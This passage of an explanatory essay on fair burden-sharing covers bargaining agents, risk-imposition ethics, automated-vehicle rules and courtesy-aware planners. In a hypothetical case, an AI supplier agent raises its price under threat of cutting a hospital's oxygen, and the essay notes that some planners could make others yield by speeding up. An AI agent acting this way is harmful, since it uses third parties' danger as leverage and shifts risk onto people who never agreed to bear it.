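The representatives face the same choice as before because they are instructed to value a clash at −3, so they should make the same demands as they would have made with armies. The only difference is that a clash no longer causes a war. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the average result for each country rises from 0.75 to 1. But neither country needs to know that probability to see that the change can't leave it worse off.

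This requires the representatives to treat the harmless clash as if it were a war. If they act on the knowledge that it is harmless, both may demand the desert every time. They must also avoid any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and bargain the same way in two games with the same structure.

Each country must also be able to see and trust the other's instructions, and make its own depend on them. A country that sends an army against an unarmed rival gets 5, and the rival gets −5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, including promises to disarm. Checking afterwards helps only if a country that breaks its promise loses more than it gained.

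Some games offer no harmless substitute for a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that an outside investor can provide one. In their version of chicken, the players' payoffs total 6 unless both go, in which case they crash and each gets −9. The players first make their choices on paper. If both choose to go, they don't crash, but together they must pay 24 points to an investor who bought the right to that payment in advance. This leaves them exactly as badly off as a crash would have.

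If each player goes one time in six, both go one time in 36, and that right is worth two thirds of a point. The players split the price and lose nothing by taking part, since they lose the same amount in a clash as before. But the investor makes money when they clash, so the scheme has to prevent the investor from influencing them.

Agents may still refuse such arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an agent protected from disaster might demand more, much as an insured driver might take less care. An agent can guard against this by taking part only if the other agent makes the same demands it would have made without the arrangement. Two agents might also prefer different arrangements and end up bargaining over which to use.

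Another approach is to renegotiate only after the original demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that do this and switch to an outcome that is better for both. This is like agreeing to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting.

A safe Pareto improvement removes the damage from a clash but doesn't make the bargain fairer. If Aliceland always demands the desert and Bobbesia always refrains, Aliceland gets all of it with or without armies. The guarantee also doesn't cover the people who live in the desert. They would be glad to avoid a war but have no say in which country annexes them.

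### When is holding firm ordinary bargaining?

Refusing an offer is usually harmless. If an agent won't sell a used car for less than £5,000, the buyer can keep their money and look elsewhere, no worse off than if they had never contacted the seller. A refusal imposes a risk when the other side can't safely carry on without a deal, especially if the agent helped cause that situation.

Suppose an agent sells oxygen to a hospital under a contract that ends at midnight. At 6 p.m., it doubles the price and says deliveries will stop unless the hospital agrees. No other supplier can deliver for three days. The agent is relying on the hospital to give in because patients could die otherwise.

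Announcing the new price a month earlier would have given the hospital time to find another supplier, just as a longer gap gives a driver room to brake gently. The announcement would also have been closer to a warning if the supplier's costs had doubled and it really would rather have lost the contract than kept the old price.

Disclosing the danger isn't enough alone. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, so an agent that practises brinkmanship has every reason to reveal the danger. Disclosing facts that help the other side avoid the danger is more useful, such as when supplies will run out and whether the agent can still back down. A secret commitment is worse than an open one because it creates the same risk without giving the other side a reason to concede.

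The patients differ from both negotiators because they gain nothing from a higher price and can't end the dispute by conceding. If the agent's developer leaves the patients out of the calculation, the agent will tolerate too much risk even if it estimates the hospital's limit correctly.

The supplier could protect the patients by continuing deliveries at the old price during the talks and settling any difference afterwards. It could still insist on double the price, and the hospital could still refuse and switch to another supplier. The supplier's agent would probably get a worse deal, but only because it could no longer use the patients' danger to pressure the hospital.

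## Is it fair to make others carry the burden of avoiding harm?

Most people would call it unfair that the hospital's patients could die because an oxygen supplier wants a better price. It is harder to say whether a car may make another driver brake if that delays the driver by a few seconds and spares a whole queue of traffic a long wait. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when one person may expose another to risk. Most of them concern injuries, so they need some adapting to cover the effort people make to prevent injuries.

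### Reciprocity

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) argues that people must put up with the risks that everyone imposes on everyone else. Two planes flying near each other create a similar risk of collision for both pilots, so neither pilot owes the other anything if they collide without negligence. But people on the ground do nothing to endanger a plane overhead. If it crashes into a house, the plane's pilot or owner should pay, even if the flight was worthwhile and nobody made a mistake.

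Fletcher bases this on a right to equal security, meaning that each person should have as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. Homeowners can't use this right to stop the flights, but they can claim compensation for a crash. Fletcher also excuses people who couldn't fairly be expected to avoid creating the risk, such as a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman.

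Motorists impose similar risks on each other by driving normally, and a negligent driver imposes more. An automated vehicle with nobody on board is different because it can kill the driver behind it, who can only damage property in return. Fletcher's test therefore suggests that its operator should pay for injuries even when the vehicle drives well.

Slavny objects in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that two other things matter more: how able each party was to avoid the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Suppose a healthy adult steps in front of an empty robotaxi to save ten seconds, and it can't stop in time. The robotaxi endangered the pedestrian far more than the pedestrian endangered it, but the pedestrian could easily have waited.

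Fletcher's partial reply is that a victim who also takes an excessive risk makes the risks reciprocal again, which is how Fletcher explains why careless victims traditionally recovered no damages. This works for two careless drivers but badly for the pedestrian, whose carelessness hardly endangers an empty vehicle.

Under Fletcher's theory, only people who are injured receive compensation, so a driver who avoids a crash by braking in time gets nothing. But one of Fletcher's main cases, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), suggests how to extend the theory. A captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably, but still made the ship's owner pay. A first mover can likewise be right to impose a burden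 on someone else and still owe them compensation.

### Overall benefit

Another test allows a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms. This test already covers the burden of avoidance, because a driver's lost time counts as a harm like any other. The cost-minimising liability rules rest on the same idea. If a merge delays the driver behind by 5 s and saves a queue 60 s in total, it passes the test unless the added crash risk outweighs the net saving of 55 s.

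The test ignores who bears the risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so the test requires the manager to send the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him because doing so would be unfair to him.

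The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives a version with much closer numbers. The choice is between a 90 per cent risk of death for one person and a 1 per cent risk for each of a hundred people. The first option leads to 0.9 deaths on average and the second to 1, so the test still puts nearly all the danger on one person to save an average of a tenth of a life.

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating traces the problem to adding up costs as if they all fell on the same person. Someone can sensibly accept a painful injection to avoid a disease, but it is a different matter if one person has the injection and another avoids the disease.

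Keating would give priority to preventing serious injuries, because they damage abilities that people need whatever they want to do in life. Some American laws require businesses to reduce risks as far as feasible, meaning as far as they can without endangering the activity itself, even if the last precautions cost more than they save. A fleet under such a rule would have to leave the largest gaps that still let it get around the city. The rule would protect the driver behind from injury, but Keating's reason for giving injuries priority does not apply to a few lost seconds.

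Supporters of the overall-benefit test can reply that it should count heavy burdens in full. If stepping aside for a robot leaves someone in pain all day, that could outweigh the time the robot saves. This is a good but incomplete reply, because if the robot saves enough other people a second each, the total will outweigh the pain.

### Consent

A passenger who books a robotaxi accepts some risk, but the driver of the car behind it has not agreed to any. Requiring everyone's actual consent would be unworkable. Hansson points out that any resident could then veto all driving in town, and the drivers could veto the resident's coal fire.

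People's behaviour doesn't necessarily show consent. Someone who has to drive to work doesn't agree to every manoeuvre by being on the road. Braking for a merging car isn't consent either, since the driver is only choosing the better of the two options that car left. Even if software correctly predicts that a driver will yield, that doesn't give it permission to merge.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know what position in society they would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two answers. John Rawls thought people would choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the best average, assuming they were equally likely to be anyone in it.

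Suppose delivery robots make 95 per cent of a town's residents better off by 10 points each, and the other 5 per cent, who find it hard to step aside, worse off by 40. The average resident gains

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 points,

so Harsanyi's residents would accept the robots. Rawls's residents would refuse them if everyone started from the same level, because the worst position would be 40 points lower. Both methods can count effort as well as injury, but a designer can't use hypothetical consent to settle the matter without first deciding how cautious the imaginary residents are.

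### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. If each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, nearly all traffic would stop, because people gain nothing from most strangers' journeys. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, so you may put me at risk by driving because I may do the same to you.

People can also exchange different kinds of risk. You might live near a factory whose products I use, while I live near one whose products you use. But such a system could be very unequal. Hansson imagines a protected upper class and a lower class that does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. To prevent this, the final rule allows a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed.

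The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version in which the system may also have to remove or make up for social inequalities caused by disease and disability. A company whose robots rely on pedestrians to step aside would then have to provide for those who can't.

The rule applies well to burdens. Everyone on a busy road gains if drivers let one another in, so a driver who brakes for a merge today benefits when someone else brakes tomorrow. The rule fits less well with the merging planner that tests drivers and chooses one who keeps a longer following distance, because cautious drivers would do most of the yielding and aggressive ones would get the same benefits for less effort.

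The rule's main weakness is that it leaves the size of the system undefined. A fleet operator could argue that its vehicles prevent so many injuries that every driver benefits overall, including those forced to brake. If the system includes all driving, the rule would allow almost any tight merge. The best answer is that Hansson requires a justification for exposing each particular person to risk. If the fleet could prevent just as many injuries without the tight merges, its safety record doesn't justify those merges.

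### Can a risk wrong someone who never gets hurt?

The philosopher John Oberdiek argued in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that putting someone at risk can itself wrong them. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely after nearly hitting someone. On Oberdiek's view, the driver has wronged that person even without causing injury or distress. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* explains that this is because people have an interest in having enough safe options to choose from, and a risk can take some of them away.

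The Jotwell reviewer isn't convinced by Oberdiek's argument. Suppose someone secretly points a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person eating dinner and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. The diner still has all the same options as before. A supporter of Oberdiek could reply that a sleeping person who is secretly locked in a room also keeps the same options if the door is unlocked before they wake, and that many people would still object to the locking.

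In a response to the review, another scholar objects to counting options. A gun aimed at someone's chair removes only the option of staying put, while a device that kills the person if they move removes every other option. The device is much worse if we count options, but the gun is the greater threat to someone who plans to stay in the chair. Measures of responsibility based on the share of safe moves that a merge removes have the same problem, because a driver who was about to slow down anyway loses little even if the merge makes most other choices unsafe.

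The revolver objection is much weaker when someone has to respond to the risk. Unlike the diner, who did nothing, a driver who brakes for a merging car has lost the option of carrying on and has made an effort to stay safe. Oberdiek's view is therefore more informative than most about the burden of avoidance, because it treats this loss as important in itself, even if nobody crashes.

A right against having risk imposed on you could also rule out almost everything people do, even putting bread in a toaster, to use Smith's example from the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers either saying that only risks above some threshold violate the right, or allowing infringements but requiring compensation for all of them. It finds serious practical problems with both.

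A threshold would be especially awkward for fleets, because a risk that seems negligible in one merge can still cause regular crashes over millions of them. Oberdiek avoids forbidding nearly all action by claiming only that imposing a risk is wrong unless something justifies it. That is reasonable, but we still need the other tests to determine what counts as a justification.

### Would payment or taking turns help?

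Banning every useful activity that carries a risk would mean giving up an enormous number of benefits. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer therefore sees compensation for the resulting harms as an important part of a compromise. The $500 was probably a good remedy for the dock owner, since the damage to a dock can be repaired with money.

Money works less well for other burdens. If an operator paid each driver 8 cents for braking, administering the payments would cost more than the payments themselves, though the operator could pay the city to improve its roads instead. When a delivery robot blocked Emily Ackerman's way off the road, she needed it to move, and a payment afterwards wouldn't have made her any safer. Compensation also doesn't give people a choice. If the price is low enough, an operator will pay it and keep making people brake, including those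 who would rather have the space than the money.

Taking turns gives people something closer to what they lost. A driver who yields today can go first tomorrow, and nobody has to put a price on it. But equal turns are fair only if yielding costs both sides about the same. Suppose a robot loses 1 point when it waits, and a pedestrian with arthritis loses 10 when stepping aside. Over ten encounters:

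| Who yields | Robot's loss | Pedestrian's loss |
|---|---|---|
| They alternate | 5 | 50 |
| Always the robot | 10 | 0 |
| Always the pedestrian | 0 | 100 |

If a robot and a pedestrian take turns waiting for each other, and each wait is ten times as burdensome for the pedestrian, the pedestrian carries ten times the robot's burden. It is better for the robot to wait every time, which also makes the total burden smallest. Taking turns doesn't make up for danger either. If one driver in 1,000 brakes too late when it is their turn to yield, the right to go first next time doesn't compensate them for their injury.

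### A merge, a robot and a supplier

The tests give different answers in three cases. In the first, an automated vehicle merges in dense traffic, which delays the driver behind by 5 s and saves a queue 60 s. In the second, a delivery robot on a pavement never makes way for anyone. It delays five pedestrians by 1 s each and saves its customer 10 s, but it sometimes blocks a wheelchair user. The third is the oxygen supplier's threat to the hospital. The table counts burdens as well as risks.

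| Test | Merge | Robot | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Passes if the vehicle also lets others in | Fails | Fails, because patients threaten nobody |
| Overall benefit | Passes if the crash risk is low | Passes if it rarely blocks anyone | Fails if the talks might break down |
| Actual consent | Fails | Fails | Fails for patients |
| Fair system | Passes if drivers share the yielding | Fails unless pedestrians benefit and disabled people can get past | Fails |
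| Loss of safe options | Needs a justification | Needs a strong one for wheelchair users | Wrongs patients even if the hospital pays in time |

Actual consent is the least useful of these tests because it rules out both the ordinary merge and the threat to the patients. The disagreement about the robot is more instructive. Adding up seconds would favour the robot even if the same elderly residents had to step aside every day for deliveries they never ordered. Hansson's rule would allow the residents to ask what they get in return.

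The supplier's case shows another gap in the overall-benefit test. Suppose the supplier is certain that the hospital will pay. The higher price then only moves money from the hospital to the supplier, and no patient is ever in danger, so the threat itself passes the test. Oberdiek's view also gives less reason to object here, because it depends on risk. The hospital's complaint is that the supplier used patients' lives to take its money, which is closer to extortion than to careless risk-taking. Tests for imposing risk therefore can't cover every unfair way of relying on someone to give in.

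### What official ethics bodies decided

Two official groups have tried to turn such ideas into rules for automated vehicles. One, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, ruled in 2017 that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. It also prohibited choosing between victims by age, sex or other personal features when a crash is unavoidable.

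The rule about uninvolved people resembles Fletcher's distinction between pilots and people on the ground. It clearly covers someone sitting outside a café, but it gives much less protection to the driver behind a merging car, who is also taking part in traffic. Because the rule applies to injuries in unavoidable crashes, it doesn't limit how often a vehicle may make people brake or step back.

The European Commission's expert group came close to addressing who should carry the burden of avoiding harm in its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. It recommended that vehicles behave differently around pedestrians, cyclists and other road users who are more exposed to harm, so that they are protected as well as everyone else. Vehicles should adapt to these people, who should not be expected to adapt to new dangers. If this rule covered pavements, a robot that waits for pedestrians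 to move would break it. The rule matters less when two cars merge, because their occupants have similar protection.

Lawmakers have adopted only parts of these recommendations. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires vehicles to put human life first when some harm is unavoidable, and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz and colleagues quote a similar rule from the ethics commission, which said that vehicles should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injuries to people. They find the act less detailed than the commission's code. For example, it doesn't settle whether a vehicle may favour someone who obeys the traffic rules over a jaywalker. The act's principles for unavoidable crashes also leave out the commission's separate protection for uninvolved people.

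The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles also forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics, and they go a little further by not letting a vehicle treat lives outside it as less important than those inside. This protects pedestrians from a manufacturer that would rather save its customers, though the rule still applies only when lives are at stake.

Britain's draft principles are closer to the expert group's recommendation because they single out people at greater risk. None of these texts specifies how much effort a vehicle may require of others. UN Regulation 157 does set a numerical limit on how hard a car changing lanes may make an approaching driver brake. But the limit applies to each lane change separately, so a fleet could make the same commuter brake every morning and still comply.

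## Can an agent be built to carry a fair share of the adjusting?

Some engineers have tried to make an automated car's planning software account for the burden the car puts on others, rather than only limiting how hard it may make them brake. They first have to choose how to measure that burden, and that choice often determines who gives way.

### Charging a car for discourtesy

Sadigh and colleagues' merging planner calculates how much the driver behind will lose, but ignores that loss when it chooses a plan. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed charging the car for it. Their planner minimises

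C_car + λ max(0, C_driver − C_baseline),

where C_car is the car's own cost and C_driver is what the other driver loses under the car's plan. C_baseline is what that driver would have lost in some alternative situation, and λ sets how heavily courtesy counts. The car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than the baseline, because people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

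In an ordinary lane change, the natural baseline is that the driver behind carries on undisturbed. In the simulations, cars with a higher λ left larger gaps when they merged, and they let the driver behind pass first if that driver was going fast enough.

The baseline matters more when a driver wants to turn right onto a road and an automated car is approaching from the left. Suppose the driver must wait 4 s if the car goes first, and the car loses 3 s if it slows down to let the driver out. With λ set to 1, the results are:

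| Baseline | Driver's wait in the baseline | Charge for going first | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | 0 s | 4 s | Slows down |
| The car does whatever helps the driver most | 0 s | 4 s | Slows down |
| The car carries on as before | 4 s | 0 s | Goes first |

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. If the baseline is that the car carries on, no value of λ will make it slow down. That is reasonable for a car with priority on a main road, but not for the delivery robot that stopped on Emily Ackerman's ramp. For that robot, carrying on means staying on the ramp, so it incurs no penalty for blocking her.

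This baseline also moves during a manoeuvre, because the software resets it to the car's latest action every tenth of a second. Once a car has started to cut in, it therefore incurs little or no extra penalty for continuing. Traffic rules would make a better baseline. A driver on a motorway would be entitled to an undisturbed lane, and a wheelchair user to a clear ramp, regardless of what the machine had just been doing.

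A car that is courteous to one driver can also inconvenience another. In one simulation, the car had to pull into the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. It was courteous only to the oncoming human driver, so it backed up to block a third car that might have got in that driver's way.

To see whether people drive courteously, the researchers fitted their model to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway and used it to predict another 53. The predictions were closer to the real paths when the model included courtesy. This suggests that drivers consider one another, although some may leave a large gap mainly to protect their own car.

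### How much should the other driver count?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that λ is hard to set. Other researchers have used different scales for the same trade-off. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, use a selfishness factor α, which gives the car's reward a weight of α and the other driver's a weight of 1 − α. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against other people's. They express it as an angle φ and have each driver maximise

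cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward.

A driver at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs both drivers equally, and one at 90° considers only the other driver. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

The scales are easy to compare in the earlier example of a car that cuts into the gap a driver wants to keep.

| λ | α | φ | Space the car takes | Distance the driver drops back | Driver's loss |
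|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 4 m | 2 m | 8 |
| 0.67 | 0.6 | 34° | 1.7 m | 0.9 m | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45° | 1.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 76° | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.1 |

When α falls from 1 to 0.6, the car gives more weight to the driver's interests. Its own reward falls by about a third, while the driver's loss falls by more than 80 per cent. A competitive car would take as much space as it could without crashing.

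Bansal and colleagues tested six values of α on 21 people and kept the results of the 19 who had a driving licence. Each person used a keyboard to drive a simulated car that had to swap lanes with an automated one before the road ended. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its lane.

| α | Person's car | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
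| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The completely unselfish car did worst. Nothing made it favor its own target lane, so it wandered, and participants rated it the least considerate. People changed lanes significantly sooner with the car set to 0.6 than with the completely selfish one. The difference in failure rates between those two settings is less convincing, because it is only two failures against five, with about 50 trials per setting.

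The experiment also can't separate the effect of kindness from that of better prediction, because the planner uses α both to choose the car's behaviour and to predict the person's. At a setting of 1, it predicts that the person will help the car reach its lane. Bansal and colleagues think this mistake is probably why the selfish car did worse than the one set to 0.6, even when measured by its own objective.

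Schwarting and colleagues estimated drivers' angles from 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Compared with a model in which drivers treated each other as obstacles that keep to their lanes, a model in which every driver was selfish predicted the cars' positions with 5 per cent less error. Estimating each driver's angle from moment to moment reduced the error by 25 per cent.

A driver's angle can change within a single merge, so it doesn't describe a fixed personality. One driver looked selfish while refusing to make room, considerate while dropping back a few seconds later, and selfish again after closing the gap. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the others, so a car that copied them would push in more.

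The researchers do not specify the car's own angle. They suggest that the car could become more competitive during merges, or that users could set the angle. A passenger in a hurry could then choose to make other people brake without giving them any say.

### Learning the usual split from people

An engineer can also estimate from recorded traffic how much of the adjusting each party usually does. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, start with the closest that two cars would come in the next second if neither braked, accelerated or steered. Their software limits how fast this distance may shrink. If staying within the limit takes a total adjustment of D, each of the two drivers must contribute at least

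D/2 + γ,

where γ is that driver's extra responsibility. The two values of γ must add up to at least zero, or the drivers might not do enough between them. For example, if D is 2 m/s and the rear driver's γ is 0.5, the rear driver must contribute 1.5 m/s. The front driver, with a γ of −0.5, contributes the other 0.5.

The researchers trained a network to estimate γ from recordings of traffic in Boston. It learned that the driver behind usually has more responsibility than the one in front. They then compared three planners in 120 simulated scenarios. The planner with the learned split and one that assumed worst-case behaviour from everyone each broke the safety limit in one scenario (0.8 per cent), while one that always split the adjustment evenly did so in three (2.5 per cent). Such small counts are weak evidence about safety. The car travelled about 6 per cent further with the learned split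 than with the worst-case assumption.

Cosner and colleagues also used their method to analyse a crash in which one car turned onto a road in front of another, and the second car kept accelerating. They thought the turning driver had acted irresponsibly but found the other driver "ultimately culpable", though they accept that people could interpret the crash differently. Their reasoning is close to the doctrine of last clear chance and has the same weakness. If software reassesses responsibility at every moment, it can lose track of who created the conflict, and a first mover can exploit that.

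Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, measure how far each driver departs from what they wanted to do. For two drivers, their model chooses the safe combination that minimises

γ₁d₁² + γ₂d₂²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the departures and the two weights add up to 1. Here a high γ means less responsibility. If both drivers' adjustments are equally effective, one with a γ of 0.8 does only a fifth of the adjusting.

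The model learned from recordings of pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. A faster car coming from behind usually overtook before changing lane, and the slower driver made room, so the model learned to give the faster car less responsibility. An automated car that followed this pattern could make other people do more of the adjusting just by speeding up.

The results also depend on guessing what people wanted. Suppose a driver slows from 25 to 20 m/s to let a car in. This counts as a sacrifice if the designer assumes the driver wanted to do 25 m/s, but not if the designer assumes 20. Remy and colleagues wrote a simple rule for what drivers want and acknowledge that it is unclear how to improve on it. Cosner and colleagues have a similar problem, because they can't tell from their data whether someone braked by choice or out of necessity.

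Even perfect estimates of who usually adjusts would not show who should. If cyclists in a city keep giving way to cars because they are frightened, the software will learn that cyclists give way.

### Sharing out the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) base the planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* on ethical principles instead of habits. It aims to distribute risk fairly among road users. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Ethical algorithm for autonomous driving weighs risks* lists the planner's five principles: minimising overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking responsibility into account, and keeping risk below a maximum acceptable level.

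These principles can conflict. Suppose a car has two possible paths with the following risks of serious injury, in chances per hundred million:

| | Passenger | Driver behind | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Path B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Path A has the lower total, but Path B is better for the cyclist, who is worst off on either path. If the maximum acceptable risk is 5, only Path B is allowed. If it is 7, both are allowed, and the designer has to decide how much the cyclist's extra risk on Path A matters.

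IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* reports that a selfish planner put cyclists at higher risk in simulations than the ethical one did. The researchers' university, the Technical University of Munich, had yet to test the software on real streets when it announced the results (TUM, 2023).

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) objects that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. Its sensors have tracked the other car throughout, so the planner estimates a low risk. The other driver, who didn't see it coming, may be in much more danger.

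They therefore have the car estimate two costs: J_car, based on what the car knows about other people's movements, and J_others, based on how well those people can predict the car. The collective planner minimises

(J_car + J_others)/2

together with a penalty for straying from its route and intended speed. In 683 simulated scenarios, it took 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk for itself than a planner that considered only J_car, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A planner that considered only J_others did worst overall. It put its own car at considerable risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did.

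Many people might accept such a trade. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

The collective planner isn't always cautious. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well. When they assumed that drivers were less sure, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. This is sensible if the assumption is right, since drivers are safer when they see a merge coming. But the researchers chose the level of uncertainty by hand, and a planner that wrongly assumed a driver was watching could cut in front of someone looking at a phone.

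The other road users in these simulations also never reacted to the car, so the study can't show how much the planner would make others brake on a real road. Its measure of risk leaves out the effort people make to avoid a crash.

### Waiting to see whether the driver yields

Contingency planning deals with the danger that the other driver won't react as expected. The car prepares one plan in case the driver yields and another in case the driver doesn't, and both begin with the same movements. It minimises

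C(start) + p C(yields) + (1 − p) C(doesn't yield),

where p is the chance that the driver yields, and both plans must be safe. The car doesn't commit itself until it has seen what the driver does. Liu and colleagues' merging controller works partly this way, since some of its paths abort the lane change.

The 15 m merge leaves too little time for this. Suppose the merging car signals and stays in its own lane for 2 s, which gives the driver behind 1.5 s to react and the software 0.5 s to detect the reaction. If the driver continues at 25 m/s, only 5 m of the gap is left by then. Even a driver who had started to brake gently would be too close, so the merging car should let the other car pass, which takes about 5 s.

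If the car signals when the gap is still 25 m, it can see how the other driver responds before deciding whether to change lanes. After 2 s, a driver who has started to brake gently is still about 15 m behind and needs less than 1 m/s² of braking to avoid contact. If the driver hasn't slowed, the car stays in its lane and waits about 5 s for the other car to pass.

| What the driver does | Merging car's delay |
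|---|---|
| Yields | 2 s |
| Doesn't yield | 7 s |
| Average if 90% of drivers yield | 2.5 s |

The car doesn't rely on the driver for the first 2 s, and after that it relies on them only if they have already begun to make room. The driver could still change their mind, so the car should keep watching and be ready to accelerate or move back.

A car on a slip road also needs enough road to stop. At 20 m/s, it needs 67 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², plus the 40 m it travels while signalling for 2 s. If it starts signalling less than 107 m before the lane ends, it may have to brake harder or force its way in.

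A car with an escape route can try to merge in front of more drivers, so it may also burden more of them. If four drivers slow down when they see its signal but then change their minds, and a fifth lets it in, one merge has slowed five people. The planner therefore needs a penalty for discourtesy as well as an escape route, and the penalty should include failed attempts.

### Courtesy across a whole fleet

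A rule that works well for two cars may not work for a whole motorway. Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023), in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, simulated a motorway on which every car was automated and could ask another to make room. The rule that scored best for average speed, safety and fairness made a car yield if the merging car would gain at least as much speed as the yielding car would lose. For example, a car would slow from 15 to 9 m/s if this let a merging car speed up from 1 to 9 m/s.

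A rule that seemed fairer made a car yield only if yielding brought the two cars' speeds closer to the average for all traffic. It worked in light and moderate traffic but failed in heavy traffic, where the average was so low that letting a car merge and speed up could move its speed further from the average. Cars therefore did not make room, and the jam got worse.

The researchers also gave cars different levels of courtesy. In about one or two runs in ten, nobody yielded and the cars trying to change lanes averaged less than 5 m/s. Traffic flowed better when every car had the same moderate level of courtesy. This is a reason not to let passengers choose their own car's setting, even if most would choose a considerate one.

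Jiang and colleagues measured fairness by how unequal the cars' speeds were at each moment, using the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all the speeds are the same. This measure can't show whether the same people always make room, because the result can be the same whether 100 cars each yield once or one car yields 100 times.

Penalising a car for discourtesy in each encounter has the same flaw. The operator could correct this by raising the penalty each time its cars make people brake at the same place in one morning. This would protect regular commuters without requiring the fleet to recognise them.

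Courtesy also gives people a reason to push in, as Cooper and colleagues' participants did on the one-lane bridge. A baseline taken from the traffic rules would help a little. Someone who takes the car's turn has no claim to extra room, so the car need only slow down as much as safety requires. But people who know the car must avoid hitting them can still exploit that.

### What operators could publish

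Waymo publishes crash and injury rates, but it is unclear whether any operator regularly publishes how much braking its cars cause. The calculation isn't the obstacle, since Jiang and colleagues recorded the braking each merge required in their simulations, using the closing speed and the gap. Operators could publish several figures:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Merges that require someone to brake harder than 3 m/s², per 1,000 miles and per 1,000 merges | How often the cars cut in sharply |
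| Total speed that other drivers lose because of the cars | How smaller burdens add up |
| Abandoned merges after which someone had slowed down | The burden of failed attempts |
| Times a pedestrian stepped back, or a car blocked a ramp or crossing | Burdens on people outside vehicles |

The rate per merge matters because an operator could improve its rate per mile just by driving more on empty motorways. The total speed lost also matters, because a fleet could make thousands of merges that each require braking at 2.9 m/s² and still report no sharp braking.

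A fleet's records also contain the opposite burden, since its own cars have to brake when people merge in front of them. Its share of the adjusting is

speed its cars lose for others / (speed its cars lose for others + speed others lose for its cars).

If the fleet's cars slow down by a total of 600 m/s over a week to make room for other drivers, and other drivers slow down by 400 m/s to make room for them, the fleet does 60 per cent of the adjusting. A low share would be a warning sign, but a high one wouldn't prove the fleet was fair to everyone. Its cars could give way to aggressive drivers and still push in front of cautious ones, so the operator should also report separate figures for drivers who keep long following distances and those who keep short ones.

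If a car made another driver brake sharply once every 1,000 miles, researchers could detect a 50 per cent increase by comparing about 80,000 miles of driving before a software change with another 80,000 after it. Using rear-end crashes instead would require 300 million miles before the change and 300 million after. The researchers would also need a sample of the raw records, because an operator that counted its own sharp merges could miss a driver who braked just after leaving its sensors' view.
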